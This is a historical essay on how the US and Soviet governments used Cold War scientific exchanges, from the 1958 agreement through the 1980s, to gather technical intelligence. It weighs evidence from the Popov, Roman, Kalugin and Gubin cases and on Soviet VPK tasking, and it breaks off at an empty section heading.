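# US–Soviet Scientific Exchanges in the Cold War as Channels for Intelligence Gathering

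## The exchange agreements and what each government wanted from them

From 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged scientists, students, engineers and performers under formal agreements, and some form of exchange continued until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Both governments also used the visits to collect technical intelligence. Soviet scientists came to American laboratories with questions that their authorities wanted answered, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) questioned American scientists when they came home. Officials in Washington argued for nearly three decades over which side gained more. The argument matters again because contacts between American and Chinese scientists on AI safety raise the same fear that a rival will learn more than it gives away. Much of the evidence comes from American agencies that ran the exchanges, monitored them or wanted them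 cut back, so it helps to know who produced a figure and why.

### From Geneva to the 1958 agreement

In mid-1955, during a brief thaw, the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met at Geneva. When their foreign ministers discussed East–West contacts later that year, the three Western governments proposed a 17-point programme, which the Soviet side rejected. Soviet negotiators suggested instead that some of the proposals might work as bilateral arrangements, according to *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), a history from the National Research Council, whose parent academy ran many of the later visits.

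Visits began before there was any agreement. A Soviet farm delegation toured Iowa in 1955, and the CIA's *Informal History*, an undated internal account from about 1974, records that the White House soon asked the agency for all the intelligence it had obtained from the delegation. President Eisenhower wanted a more deliberate approach. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, drafted a new policy himself and defended it on 28 June 1956 before the National Security Council, the government's senior committee on foreign and defence policy.

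The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 289th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) suggests that nobody present was naive about Soviet intentions. Dulles himself said that Moscow wanted technical information from exchanges, as well as precedents it could use to press weaker countries. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that every Soviet visitor would be hand-picked, while Americans in the Soviet Union would see only what their hosts chose to show them. J. Edgar Hoover, director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), cited Soviet visitors who had engaged in espionage during the previous six months. Those present disagreed over whether to run the risk. Dulles held that the United States might have to accept a loss on a particular exchange to secure a net advantage across the whole programme. George Humphrey, the Treasury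 Secretary, said more bluntly that the government had to decide whether it was going to fight the Soviet Union or live with it.

Eisenhower approved the policy the next day, and it became NSC 5607. Dulles's draft, the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, lists five objectives: to give Soviet citizens facts about the outside world, to bring them challenging ideas, to make them want more personal security, to make them want more consumer goods, and to encourage nationalism in Moscow's satellites. The list mentions neither science nor intelligence. The CIA account adds that the thinking behind NSC 5607 included three safeguards: the intelligence agencies would advise the State Department on proposed exchanges, they would collect foreign intelligence from American participants, and the FBI would handle counter-intelligence at home. Officials who ran that side of the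 programme wrote this account from memory almost two decades later, and it may make the planning look neater than it was. But they also date the first interagency committee on exchanges to before June 1956, so collecting intelligence was probably part of the design from the start.

Negotiations with Moscow began in October 1957 and took three months. On 27 January 1958, William Lacy, the State Department's special assistant for East–West exchanges, and Georgy Zarubin, the Soviet ambassador, signed the Lacy–Zarubin agreement in Washington. It covered industry, agriculture, medicine, education, film, exhibitions, the performing arts, sport and tourism as well as science. *Lacy—Zarubin Agreement of 1958* (Reinhardt and Nemudrov, 2023) credits the pragmatism of officials on both sides for how specific the text was.

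The general agreement first ran for two years, and the governments renewed it at roughly two-year intervals until 1973, when they extended it to 1979. Byrnes (1976), who had done research in the Soviet Union under one of the programmes, found in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* that the number of visitors rose and fell with political relations, with a lag of about two years. Academic exchange was lowest in 1967, after Khrushchev's fall and the American escalation in Vietnam, when the total was 30 percent below the average of the previous nine years. Talks on a further renewal broke down in late 1979, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended them, according to a background paper in the Reagan Library's *Agreement with the USSR on Contacts, Exchanges and Cooperation*. Krasnyak (2020) describes the exchanges as unbroken until the Soviet Union dissolved, which is true of the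 visits but not of the general agreement.

### The academies and the universities

At Soviet request, the 1958 agreement allowed a separate arrangement between the two countries' academies of sciences. Detlev Bronk, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was reluctant to make one because he thought scientists should be able to travel without any organisation's permission. He also saw that the two academies were badly matched. The Soviet Academy controlled the institutes that did nearly all Soviet basic research, while the American academy was an honorific and advisory society with no laboratories. It could only ask universities, companies and government laboratories to receive a guest. Bronk still signed an agreement on 9 July 1959, and the interacademy exchange began.

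The agreement, which the National Research Council reprints, provided for three kinds of visit in 1959 and 1960. About twenty prominent scientists from each country would lecture and look at research in progress. Others would spend a month surveying work in a named field. A smaller group, six from each side, would do research for five or six months each. Visits of up to several weeks dominated the early years, but stays of up to a year had become common by the late 1960s.

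Graduate students and young teachers travelled under a different arrangement, between the Inter-University Committee and the Soviet Ministry of Higher Education. A group of American universities had founded the committee in 1956 to get specialists in Russian studies into the Soviet Union. Under the 1958 agreement, it began exchanges in which each participant spent a semester or an academic year on research. The International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX) later took over the work. The two sides also tried to let universities deal with each other directly, and planned to pair Harvard with Leningrad, Columbia with Moscow, Yale with Kiev and Indiana with Tashkent. But Soviet universities had no authority of their own, and the ministry sometimes kept letters from Harvard's president instead of passing them on. The two sides abandoned the scheme in 1962.

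The best-known total for the early period comes from *The Scientific and Cultural Exchange*, an article McGrath wrote for the CIA's in-house journal soon after the 1962 renewal. Citing the State Department, he reported 7,000 Soviet and American participants in more than 615 projects in the first four years. McGrath was defending the exchanges against a colleague who thought them a bad deal, and his total includes dancers, athletes and farm delegations. The number of scientists was far smaller. The table gives the quotas and counts that Byrnes and the National Research Council report, with McGrath's total for comparison. A person-month is one visitor for one month.

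| Programme | Period | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| All fields together | First four years | About 7,000 people from both countries, over 615 projects |
| Interacademy exchange | 1959–60 | From each side: about 20 prominent scientists, 17 or 18 one-month survey visits, 32 person-months of research |
| Interacademy exchange | Two years from 1962 | From each side: about 25 researchers (150 person-months), 20 lecturers (20), 10 survey visitors (10) |
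| Interacademy exchange | Mid-1970s | 167 person-months a year in each direction |
| Interacademy exchange | Early 1980s | 50 person-months a year |
| Graduate students and young scholars | 1974 and 1975 | 50 placed from each side in 1974; all 52 nominees placed in 1975 |
| Senior scholars in the humanities and social sciences | From 1966 | 12 scholars, 55 person-months per agreement |
| Public health | 1958–72 | 70 delegations (about 135 American and 100 Soviet doctors); 56 American and 64 Soviet researchers |

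The figures for the interacademy exchange do not quite agree. Byrnes wrote that the exchange stayed the same size after 1964, when the new agreement repeated the 1962 quotas of 90 person-months a year. The National Research Council's figure for the mid-1970s is 167, nearly double that. Either the academies went well beyond the old quotas or the two sources count different things. The programme was small in either case, since even 167 person-months a year amounts to about fourteen Soviet scientists in the United States at any one time. It later fell to 50 person-months because of budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the American side.

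### Arranging a visit, and the rule of reciprocity

Under the 1959 agreement, the sending academy wrote to its counterpart at least three months before a proposed visit, naming the scientist, the problems that interested him, the dates and the institutions he hoped to see. If the host academy accepted, the sender gave ten days' notice of departure. The sending side paid for travel to and from the host country and a monthly stipend of $250 to $500 for Soviet scientists in the United States and 2,500 to 5,000 rubles for Americans in the Soviet Union. The host paid for lodging, medical care, travel inside the country and the materials and photocopies that the agreed work required. It also had to provide free access to laboratories, libraries and archives.

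Although the clauses of the agreements matched, the two academies chose their travellers differently. Byrnes reports that the Soviet Academy identified the fields in which Soviet science was weakest and then assigned selected scholars to a mission abroad. The American academy tried to help any competent scientist who wanted to go. A State Department office directed the programme and consulted other government bodies, including a committee of the intelligence agencies, before deciding on a Soviet request. Each government made the final decision on visitors by granting or refusing visas.

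The United States responded to the imbalance with a rule of reciprocity, under which it would admit a Soviet visit only in return for comparable access in the Soviet Union. The idea predated the agreements. At the 1956 council meeting, Secretary of Commerce Sinclair Weeks insisted on a quid pro quo for every Soviet industrial team, and the White House asked for "true reciprocity" in its announcement of the new policy, which Physics Today's *US‐Soviet Exchanges Urged* (1956) reprinted. In practice, the agreements set equal quotas and the State Department compared access case by case. When two Soviet scientists asked in 1962 to spend two months at New York University's computing centre, the department held up the visit pending a review of reciprocity. Soviet negotiators had just refused to include an exchange of automation specialists in the new agreement.

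Reciprocity worked only as long as the Soviet government had to deal with a single American counterpart. In 1961 it set up an institute that approached American organisations one by one, outside the formal programmes, and by 1964 the State Department was insisting that all exchanges go through the agreements. The agreements could not ensure that both countries learned equally from equal numbers of visits. Few American scientists of the 1950s knew Russian, and most believed that their own country was ahead and they would learn little from a visit. The United States could therefore demand comparable laboratory access and still have too few scientists who wanted to use it.

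### The bargain

Much of what the United States gained from the agreements came from the cultural exchanges, which the Soviet Union accepted in return for scientific visits. McGrath says that the American side could not have negotiated the cultural programme without those visits. In his account, Moscow could exploit the sections of the agreement on science, industry, agriculture, health and education, while the United States had the advantage in those on exhibitions, films, publications, broadcasting and tourism, which lowered Soviet barriers. According to the National Research Council, the American government often withheld approval of technology visits until the Soviet side gave way on cultural and informational ones.

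The Geneva episode suggests that neither government would have signed an agreement containing only the exchanges the other wanted. Dulles said the Soviets had rejected the 17 points because they offered the exchanges Washington valued and left out those Moscow wanted. Under his own policy paper, officials were to accept Soviet proposals that looked like "an acceptable and necessary price" for American aims.

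The United States gained contact with the Soviet public on a scale that Stalin's government had never allowed. The American exhibition in Moscow in 1959 drew 2.7 million people, and eight smaller ones between 1961 and 1967 drew 4.8 million more. Some 35,000 American tourists visited the Soviet Union in the first four years, while 1,200 Soviet tourists visited the United States. Moscow also benefited from the cultural exchanges. The Moiseyev dance company grossed $1.5 million on its first American tour, and the State Department listed a favourable image abroad as one of the two main Soviet goals. The American public preferred the exchanges its own government wanted. In a Harris poll of December 1963, 69 percent approved of exchanging young scholars, but only 34 percent approved of exchanging scientists and engineers.

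All of this is American testimony about Soviet motives. The field lists attached to the 1959 interacademy agreement are better evidence because they record what each side asked to see. Soviet scientists asked for the latest American spectroscopic apparatus, automatic control, aeroelasticity and gas dynamics, information theory and metallurgical processes. The Americans asked for cosmic rays, lake biology, weather prediction, celestial mechanics and conditioned reflexes in primates. The Soviet list leans further towards engineering. Even so, it is hard to read as the kind of wish list for weapons technology that Soviet military planners also compiled. More than half of its one-month topics were in biology, biochemistry or medicine, and six of the fourteen, including influenza and organ transplantation, also appear on the American list.

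The student exchange shows the bargain most clearly. Both countries sent similar numbers of people for similar lengths of time, but the great majority of Soviet participants in the academic exchanges were scientists, while the American programme was mainly for specialists in Russian studies and the humanities.

### The bilaterals of the 1970s

Détente changed the scale and method of the exchanges. Between 1972 and 1974 Washington and Moscow signed a series of cooperation agreements, each covering a single field, which American officials nicknamed the bilaterals. Henry Kissinger promoted them as a centrepiece of better relations, while Byrnes thought the Soviet Union desperately needed Western scientific and technical help. The CIA account lists eight agreements: environmental protection, medicine, space, science and technology, agriculture, the oceans, transport and atomic energy. The National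 Research Council counts eleven, presumably because the last ones were signed after the CIA account was written. Most ran for five years, but the atomic energy agreement ran for ten.

Whereas the older programmes had moved individuals and delegations, the bilaterals set up standing projects with joint symposia, long-term exchanges of scientists and exchanges of technology. A single American agency, such as NASA for space, took charge of each agreement, and the State Department, which had directed the earlier exchanges, now only monitored them. The science and technology agreement alone had twelve or thirteen topics, one of which, energy, had eight or nine sub-topics, each with its own working group of officials, academics and company staff. The CIA's author complained that the government had argued from 1955 to 1958 over how to handle exchanges before it signed anything, but was discussing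 how to handle the bilaterals only after signing them. Byrnes attributed most of the rise in American visitors after 1972 to brief trips by planning teams, and in 1975 he judged the joint research "all potential and little performance as yet".

### What a visitor could take home

Whether any of these visits did harm depends on what a scientist can learn from one. The most useful scheme comes from a panel that the National Academy of Sciences convened in the early 1980s under Dale Corson of Cornell University. Its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), dealt with leakage, the passing of information useful to a rival's military or strategic programmes, whether or not anyone breaks a law. The Corson panel distinguished four kinds of information that a foreign government might want from researchers:

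- scientific theory;
- knowledge of who is working on what in a field, and how far they have got;
- information embodied in scientific and technical equipment;
- know-how, the detailed grasp of experiments and procedures that people gain by watching and doing.

Theory and news of a field's progress spread through papers, lectures and conversation, so a rival can pick up a good deal of both without sending anyone. Equipment has to be physically moved. Know-how mostly goes unpublished, because papers leave out most of the small adjustments that made an experiment work. The panel compared its spread to an apprenticeship, in which the visitor takes part in ongoing research. On a month's tour, an alert physicist can learn which laboratory leads its field and what apparatus it has bought, but learning to run the apparatus as well as the hosts do may take most of a year of laboratory work.

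For this reason American intelligence agencies worried more about long laboratory stays than about delegations, which were far more visible. They based this concern on how skills spread among scientists rather than on measured losses. It was consistent with the exchanges' shift from tours of a few weeks towards research visits of up to a year. In principle an American could learn the same way in a Soviet institute, but many of the Americans who stayed longest had gone to study Russian history or literature and spent their year in archives and libraries.

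## How the Soviet Union tasked visiting scientists and students

Western governments learned how Soviet officials decided what to collect abroad largely from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and lieutenant colonel in the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. After a posting in Paris, he returned to Moscow at the end of 1970, where he evaluated the scientific and technical material that KGB officers sent home. In 1980 he offered to spy for the DST, the French counter-intelligence service, which gave him the codename Farewell. Oleson (2024) reports in *Farewell Dossier* that from the spring of 1981 Vetrov handed over some 4,000 pages and identified 250 KGB officers who were collecting technology in the West. The French shared the papers with the CIA later that year.

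The fullest public description of the Soviet system is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The Pentagon did not name Vetrov, but he was probably a main source. Mikhail Tsypkin, who wrote the Heritage Foundation's *US Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986), believed the data came from the French. The numbers roughly match, since the Pentagon counted nearly 300 officers of the same kind abroad. Figures that Soviet officials compiled for their superiors are better evidence than outside estimates, but the Pentagon chose which figures to print, and it wanted tighter controls on technology. Vetrov worked at the desk where finished material arrived, so he could see what had come in and how its users rated it. He probably knew less about what scientists had been told before they left for the United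 States.

### One requirement, from request to grade

In the early 1980s the Soviet Ministry of the Electronics Industry wanted the Fairchild/Xincom memory tester, an American machine that checks whether memory chips work. Soviet engineers meant to copy the tester, which would also help them copy Western chips. The ministry hoped to buy more testers for its production lines as well.

Requests like this came mostly from design bureaus, the offices where each defence industry developed its weapons and equipment. They went up to the VPK, the Military Industrial Commission, whose members included the ministers for aviation, missiles, electronics, shipbuilding and nuclear weapons. The VPK turned each approved request into a requirement, an entry on a list of things to obtain abroad. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the entries recorded which ministry wanted the item, what it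 wanted, how much the collectors could spend and which organisations should do the collecting. Some also named the firm or even the person that had the item.

By the early 1980s the VPK was issuing between 3,000 and 5,000 new, amended or renewed requirements a year, which it ranked by urgency. Three ministries jointly asked for memory components for a cruise missile's computer, and the VPK marked that request "most critical". It controlled a purchasing fund of about half a billion rubles a year, which American analysts converted to roughly $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power. The VPK set aside more than 50,000 rubles, or about $140,000, for documents on the control system of the American space shuttle.

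To fill these requirements, the VPK could call on the KGB, the GRU (Soviet military intelligence), the Ministry of Foreign Trade, the Academy of Sciences, the State Committee for Science and Technology (GKNT) and the State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations. For the memory tester, it named the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB. The KGB and the GRU passed some requirements on to Eastern European intelligence services, of which the East German, Polish and Hungarian services were especially successful.

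Within the KGB, this work belonged to Directorate T, which was set up in 1970 and had about 1,000 officers by the mid-1980s. The nearly 300 who served abroad made up Line X. Most had scientific training, and they usually posed as science attachés or trade officials, although some travelled as members of academic exchanges. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad, whose jobs all included collecting scientific information. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the GRU seemed to use academic exchanges as cover less than the KGB did.

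The collectors obtained the tester. Soviet engineers copied its design concepts for their own machine, which the Pentagon said saved them several hundred man-years of work. The ministries then evaluated what they had received and estimated how many rubles they had saved. An acquisition might redirect a project, start a new one, raise the technical level of existing work, or let researchers skip or shorten a stage. The VPK combined these evaluations in a yearly report for the head of government and the Communist Party's Central Committee, and sent copies to the headquarters of the collecting organisations. A KGB evaluator could therefore have seen other agencies' results as well as his own agency's, which may be how figures for the GRU and the GKNT reached the West.

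Everyone who contributed to these reports had a reason to claim success, since ministries could use good results to justify their next requests and collectors could take credit for them. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings, but still judged the estimates conservative because they left out capital costs and counted each saving only in the year of acquisition.

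Accounts also differ on how often the collectors succeeded. According to the Pentagon, they wholly or partly met about a third of requirements each year, while Oleson puts Line X's success rate at 66 to 75 percent. The two figures may measure different things. The Pentagon also found that the intelligence services and their East European partners accounted for 60 to 70 percent of all fully met requirements, and someone may have reported that share as a success rate.

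### Where a visiting scientist came in

No exchange visitor helped obtain the tester. A traveller might be involved when the VPK gave a requirement to the GKNT or the Academy of Sciences, but there is much less published evidence of what happened next. The Soviet Academy chose its travellers to fill gaps in Soviet science, and the KGB had to certify each of them as politically reliable. The Heritage Foundation quotes an instruction that departing scientists should disclose only facts that Soviet authorities had already cleared for publication abroad. Officials may have told them at the same time what to bring back, but neither the Heritage Foundation nor the Pentagon published a briefing of that kind.

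The scientist wrote a report when he returned, and a ministry could presumably grade it as it would a purchased machine or a stolen blueprint. American officials assumed these reports existed but did not publish one.

The GKNT's dual role makes it especially hard to separate intelligence collection from ordinary cooperation. American companies knew it as a partner because the bilateral agreements encouraged them to sign their own agreements with it. For the VPK, it collected technology, processed what other agencies collected and monitored how well the defence industries absorbed it. The GKNT also issued its own requirements for collection at American universities, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense describes as mainly for fundamental research with both civilian and military uses. A visiting chemist studying catalysis might have been serving a civilian plant, a weapons programme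 or both, and might not have known which.

Frank Carlucci, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, believed that Soviet officials pursued one objective through several programmes. His evidence is in a letter to the journal *Science*, reproduced in the CIA's *Scientific Exchanges and U.S. National Security* (1982). The Soviet side had wanted an exchange on fracture mechanics and on superplasticity, the ability of some metals to stretch a long way without breaking. An American government scientist stopped it because both subjects had military uses. Carlucci wrote that the Soviet side later got the information anyway, through a new joint topic on corrosion. An office in Moscow could have kept track of the request and found another way to meet it. But since corrosion and fracture are closely related, metallurgists interested in how metals fail could also have raised the subject again at the next opportunity.

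The GKNT, the Academy and the State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations together met about a fifth of the requirements that collectors fully satisfied, but supplied only about 5 percent of what the Soviet ministries valued most. The Office of the Secretary of Defense credits the three bodies with acquiring a powerful acoustic vibrator for work on naval sonar and data for low-frequency submarine sonars. A visiting researcher could have picked up the data, but is unlikely to have brought back the vibrator. The three bodies' share therefore cannot be used to measure what exchange scientists took home.

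### Officers, co-opted scientists and ordinary travellers

Soviet visitors fell into three groups with different instructions. Some were KGB or GRU officers posing as scientists or students, and they were likely to look for people who might hand over secrets. Others were co-opted scientists, real researchers who had agreed, perhaps under pressure, to carry out a task for an intelligence service during the trip. The task might be to find out how one piece of apparatus worked. The rest were ordinary scientists who came to do research and only had to report on it when they got home. They learned what any competent colleague would learn in the same laboratory, which could still be useful to a weapons designer.

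Nobody has published a count of the three. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet organisations helped send about 2,000 Soviet and East European citizens to the United States each year for purposes other than tourism. It estimated that "a portion" probably responded to important VPK requirements and that intelligence services had co-opted "many" Soviet scientific personnel "to some degree". These terms are too vague to calculate a proportion from.

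It is easier to estimate an upper limit for the number of officers. Line X had fewer than 300 people abroad. Its largest groups were in Bonn, Cologne, London, New York, Tokyo and Vienna, and most of its officers had embassy or trade jobs. Few of them can have been working in American laboratories in any one year, unless the KGB left short-term travellers out of that total. East European officers would add to the number, and the GRU might have sent some as well.

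The Pentagon compared the number of military research needs that the VPK had linked to particular American universities with the number of visiting scientists whose backgrounds matched those needs. It found a rough correlation but acknowledged that there was "little data" showing that specific scientists had been ordered to collect for military projects. The correlation would probably have appeared even without such orders. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, was strong in many of the fields that interested weapons designers, and that strength would also have attracted engineers with no connection to the VPK.

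The Heritage Foundation counted Soviet visitors in the IREX student exchange by home institution. It listed ten institutes known for training military researchers, which together had sent 36 people in a decade, including eleven from the Moscow Institute of Engineering Physics. The Heritage Foundation took this as confirmation of a military bias. But it also reported that 1,770 Soviet participants had come through this exchange and its predecessor between 1958 and 1983, or about 70 a year. At that rate the 36 were about one visitor in twenty, and even if the yearly total had fallen by half they would have been one in ten. The count of military researchers may be too low if the list is incomplete, or too high because an institute that trained weapons designers could also train civilian physicists.

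In the same paper, Tsypkin wrote that Moscow usually avoided sending people from weapons design offices, because their purpose would have been too obvious, and preferred scientists with no apparent weapons background. If so, a visitor from a university chemistry department was as suspect as one from a military institute, and counting affiliations could not have shown that the exchanges were innocent.

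The best candidate for a scientist who collected intelligence during visits is a Hungarian physicist who, according to Carlucci's letter, often visited American laboratories and passed on to the Soviet Union what he learned about magnetic bubble memories, which store data in tiny magnetised regions of a thin film. Carlucci did not say whether the physicist was acting on instructions. Three years after the letter, the Office of the Secretary of Defense listed bubble memory technology among Soviet acquisitions, for use in tactical missiles, and attributed it to unnamed collectors other than the KGB and the GRU. The two accounts are consistent, but neither mentions the other.

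### Popov and Roman

In his 1962 article *Unfair Exchange*, published in the CIA's in-house journal, Amos Wylie used two recent visits to argue that exchanges in weapons-related fields harmed the United States.

Wylie's main example was Yuri Popov, a senior scientist at the Lebedev Institute of Physics in Moscow. Popov did research at Harvard under the interacademy exchange and also visited MIT, Columbia, the California Institute of Technology and the University of California. He worked on lasers, which were then two years old and which American magazines were describing as a future defence against missiles. Two American scientists recorded their impressions of him. One was a professor of electrical engineering whose laboratory Popov visited for a week in February 1962, and the other was a physicist at a large research organisation who had dinner with him.

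These two accounts show fairly clearly what Popov wanted. He told the professor he was a "maser-laser man" (the maser was the laser's microwave forerunner) and said his institute was extremely interested in using a ruby device to burn through materials. He was fascinated by an American one that could burn through six razor blades. He told the physicist he wanted to buy a complete American laser and American ruby crystals, which he thought were better than Soviet ones. He also asked about the Golay cell, a detector of infrared radiation.

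What Popov learned is much less certain. He read the latest American publications throughout his stay, and the physicist found that Popov knew more than he did on some points. The physicist could not answer the question about the detector, and Wylie does not say whether Popov managed to buy the crystals or the laser. Popov boasted that his country could just come to America and buy all the technical information it needed. The physicist took this to mean publications on open sale, which the Soviet Union could have bought without sending Popov to Harvard.

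The rest is inference. The physicist thought that Popov had "probably" been instructed to absorb as much as possible. He concluded from the question about the detector that the Soviet Union had neither the device nor any literature on it. Wylie wrote that Popov was an agent who had apparently succeeded and was now in Moscow helping the Soviet Union win the race for a laser weapon, but he gave no evidence from Moscow. Part of the alarm came from the professor's private opinion, which proved far too optimistic, that a laser could destroy a missile in flight within five years. The Lebedev Institute was also not behind in this field. Two of its physicists, Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, shared the Nobel Prize in 1964 for the research that led to the maser and the laser. A visit could still have shown Popov how good American rubies and apparatus were, and he seems to have thought his own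 side was weaker in those areas.

Wylie's case against Oleg Roman is weaker. Roman taught powder metallurgy, the making of metal parts by pressing and heating powders, at the University of Minsk, where 30 or 40 people worked under him. Although he already ran a laboratory, he came to the Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State as an exchange student. He did research there and attended professional meetings, including one between American specialists and two other visiting Soviet metallurgists. He plainly wanted to learn about powder metallurgy, but Wylie does not name any process he asked about or anything he found out. Wylie's conclusion rests on a prediction that Roman's report and his questioning by Soviet intelligence officers "should provide" a substantial contribution. Two decades later, the VPK sought information on powder metal processing from American universities. This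 makes it more likely that Soviet industry was interested in Roman's subject, but it does not show that anyone had given him a task.

### Kalugin and the engineer from Thiokol

Oleg Kalugin is the clearest example of an intelligence officer in an exchange, although he studied journalism rather than science. He enrolled in Columbia University's journalism school in 1958 as one of the first Soviet students to come under the new agreement. Kalugin (2009) admits in *Spymaster* that he was already a KGB officer and that the KGB had sent him, although The New York Times profiled him as a young man whose professors had chosen him for the exchange. In a short biography, Texas Tech University also states that the KGB recruited him before he went to Columbia.

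By his own account, Kalugin recruited an American rocket engineer in August 1959, after his academic year had ended, when he was working as a guide at a Soviet exhibition in New York. Retellings can give the impression that he was still a student. As Kalugin walked home one evening, a man with a Russian accent, who was with his Chinese wife, stopped him and complained that Khrushchev's Soviet Union was not communist enough. When Kalugin asked about his work, the man said he was a rocket engineer at Thiokol, a chemical company that produced solid rocket fuel. Kalugin suggested that he share what he knew with Soviet scientists, and the man agreed.

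Kalugin's KGB contact at the Soviet mission suspected an FBI trap. As a student, Kalugin had no diplomatic immunity, so the police could arrest him on the spot. Moscow allowed a meeting on condition that a more senior officer with immunity went too. At the engineer's house in New Jersey, the two officers received a detailed description of the fuel and how it was made, a CIA paper on the Soviet chemical industry and a test tube containing a sample of the fuel. The KGB gave its new source the codename Cook. Some people at headquarters still thought he might be an American double agent, but within about a month they decided his information was genuine.

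This is therefore the only one of the four cases in which a participant describes the transfer of secrets. The evidence is still one man's memoir, first published 35 years after the event, and his dates are hard to reconcile. He places several weeks of work at the exhibition, a first conversation late in the month, two later meetings and his return to Moscow all in August. His superiors called the material priceless and promoted him, but he does not say what Soviet rocket engineers did with it.

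Kalugin mentions no instruction to seek information on rocket fuel when he went to Columbia, and he describes the meeting as the start of his first espionage case. The exchange gave the KGB an officer who spoke good English, moved about New York freely and had an innocent reason to talk to strangers. Wylie wanted evidence of a net gain before the United States accepted more visitors in weapons-related fields, but that rule would not have kept Kalugin out, because his proposed field of study was journalism. The worry about immunity may also help explain why Line X officers more often worked from embassies and trade missions, where many of them risked nothing worse than expulsion.

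### Gubin and fuel-air explosives

Sergei Gubin's stay in 1976–77 looks much more like the visits that Wylie feared. Carlucci's letter cites him as an example of how Soviet officials misused the exchange of graduate students and young teachers. Gubin studied fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel through the air and then detonate it. According to Carlucci, he worked at a leading university under a professor who advised the US Navy on such weapons, and he ordered many documents about them from the National Technical Information Service, a government office that sold research reports. Carlucci wrote that Gubin then "returned to his work" in the Soviet Union developing fuel-air weapons.

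Carlucci did not name the university, but the Heritage Foundation identifies it as the University of Michigan. It places Gubin in the Department of Mechanical Engineering and gives his home institution as the Moscow Institute of Engineering Physics. It also cites Carlucci's letter, so its account does not independently confirm the rest of the story. It may have identified the host university from the lists of participants that IREX made public.

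Other documents make Michigan plausible. The university had a group researching this kind of explosion several years before the visit. *Fundamental Aspects Of Unconfined Explosions*, by Nicholls, Fry and colleagues, covers the first year of a three-year programme for the Air Force's weapons laboratory, which restricted the report to US government agencies in 1972. *Two Phase Detonation Studies*, by Nicholls, Pierce and colleagues, describes work for NASA on how a shock wave passes over a burning drop of fuel. But both teams belonged to Aerospace Engineering rather than Mechanical Engineering, and their sponsors were the Air Force and NASA rather than the Navy. Michigan clearly had the expertise that Gubin would have wanted, but which professor supervised him remains uncertain.

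Gubin's publications complicate the claim about results. *Distribution of spherical shock waves in a two-phase fuel mixture* (Gel'fand, Gubin and Kogarko, 1973) covered closely related physics and appeared in a Soviet journal with an English edition. A two-phase mixture here is liquid fuel dispersed in a gas, as in the cloud from a fuel-air weapon. Gubin, Borisov and colleagues submitted *Detonation rate in mixture of fuel and gaseous oxidizing agent* (1978) in December 1976, during the academic year of the visit. The name and subject make it very likely that this is the same Gubin. He was therefore already an established specialist in the subject when he came to the United States.

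Gubin may still have learned a great deal, since someone who already understands the theory is well prepared to pick up know-how, such as how another laboratory prepares its fuel or measures its explosions. But no published source identifies any know-how that he took home. Anyone could buy the documents he ordered, and Carlucci complained in the same letter that the service sold government research to anyone in the world for very little. Carlucci's statement is the only evidence that Gubin returned to weapons work, and he may have based it on intelligence that he could not publish. He did not say that the visit improved a Soviet weapon.

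Carlucci's other two examples rest even more on how a subject might be used. K. V. Rozhdestvensky studied craft that fly just above the surface on a cushion of air, and Carlucci said that American officials learned the subject of his research paper only several months after he had left. Talis Bachman, a psychologist, studied how people interact with machines. American researchers thought his subject applied directly to the flight-data displays used by military pilots, and he saw demonstrations of such work funded by the Pentagon. Carlucci cited no evidence that either man passed anything on, and he did not claim that the VPK had asked for it.

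### Wylie's presumption

Wylie argued that every visiting Soviet scientist "must be assumed to be an agent" whom the state controlled and had briefed to collect scientific intelligence, even without such evidence for each visitor. He reasoned that the Soviet government decided who could leave the country and would let a scientist go only if the visit served its aims, which included eliminating the American political system. He therefore thought that anyone who wanted exchanges in weapons-related fields to continue should have to prove, with specific evidence, that most of these exchanges had brought the United States a net gain.

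Later evidence supports several parts of this. The state did vet travellers, and the KGB did put at least one officer in the first group of students. The VPK had a system for turning engineers' requests into assignments for the Academy and the GKNT. Wylie also described the sudden recall of Oleg Pirogov, a Soviet chemist, in October 1961. The official reason was a family emergency, but Wylie had heard that the cause was Pirogov's open contempt for Soviet political officials in New York. If so, Soviet control continued after a scientist arrived, but the selection process had also approved a man who despised those officials, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that every visitor was a disciplined agent.

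State approval of a scientist's trip is weak evidence that he had an intelligence mission. A government can send a scientist abroad because it wants better civilian research or more prestige, and Soviet requests in the first interacademy agreement included influenza and organ transplantation. If "agent" means anyone whom the state could question on his return, Wylie was close to right by definition, but the word then covers a cancer researcher as well as Kalugin. If it means someone assigned to collect for the military, the Pentagon's 1985 admission counts against applying it to every visitor, because its analysts knew of thousands of VPK requirements but had little data connecting them with particular visitors.

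Tasking may also have changed over time. Carlucci wrote that until a few years earlier most Soviet visitors in the exchange of senior scholars had done very basic research that nobody objected to, but that by 1981 nearly all the nominees were proposing subjects with military uses, such as composite materials and infrared detectors. The Office of the Secretary of Defense found that the number of American universities on Soviet collection lists rose from about 20 to more than 60 between the late 1970s and early 1980s. Carlucci's account may exaggerate the change if American officials had become quicker to see a military use in a research topic. But if the visitors did change, heavy tasking in 1981 does not show that Popov or Roman had orders in 1962.

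Wylie had a better argument about published research. Defenders of the exchanges said that visitors learned little they could not have read at home, and he replied that a visit helped Soviet scientists make better use of what they read. The Heritage Foundation developed the point in 1986, arguing that there were so many journals that it was hard to tell from Moscow which laboratories and lines of research deserved attention, and that a visitor who worked among American scientists could find out. This would be true of ordinary scientists as well as co-opted ones. It also fits witnesses' accounts of Popov, who read everything he could find on lasers, and of Gubin, who ordered government reports while working with people who could tell him which ones mattered.

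## Soviet collection at conferences and on factory tours

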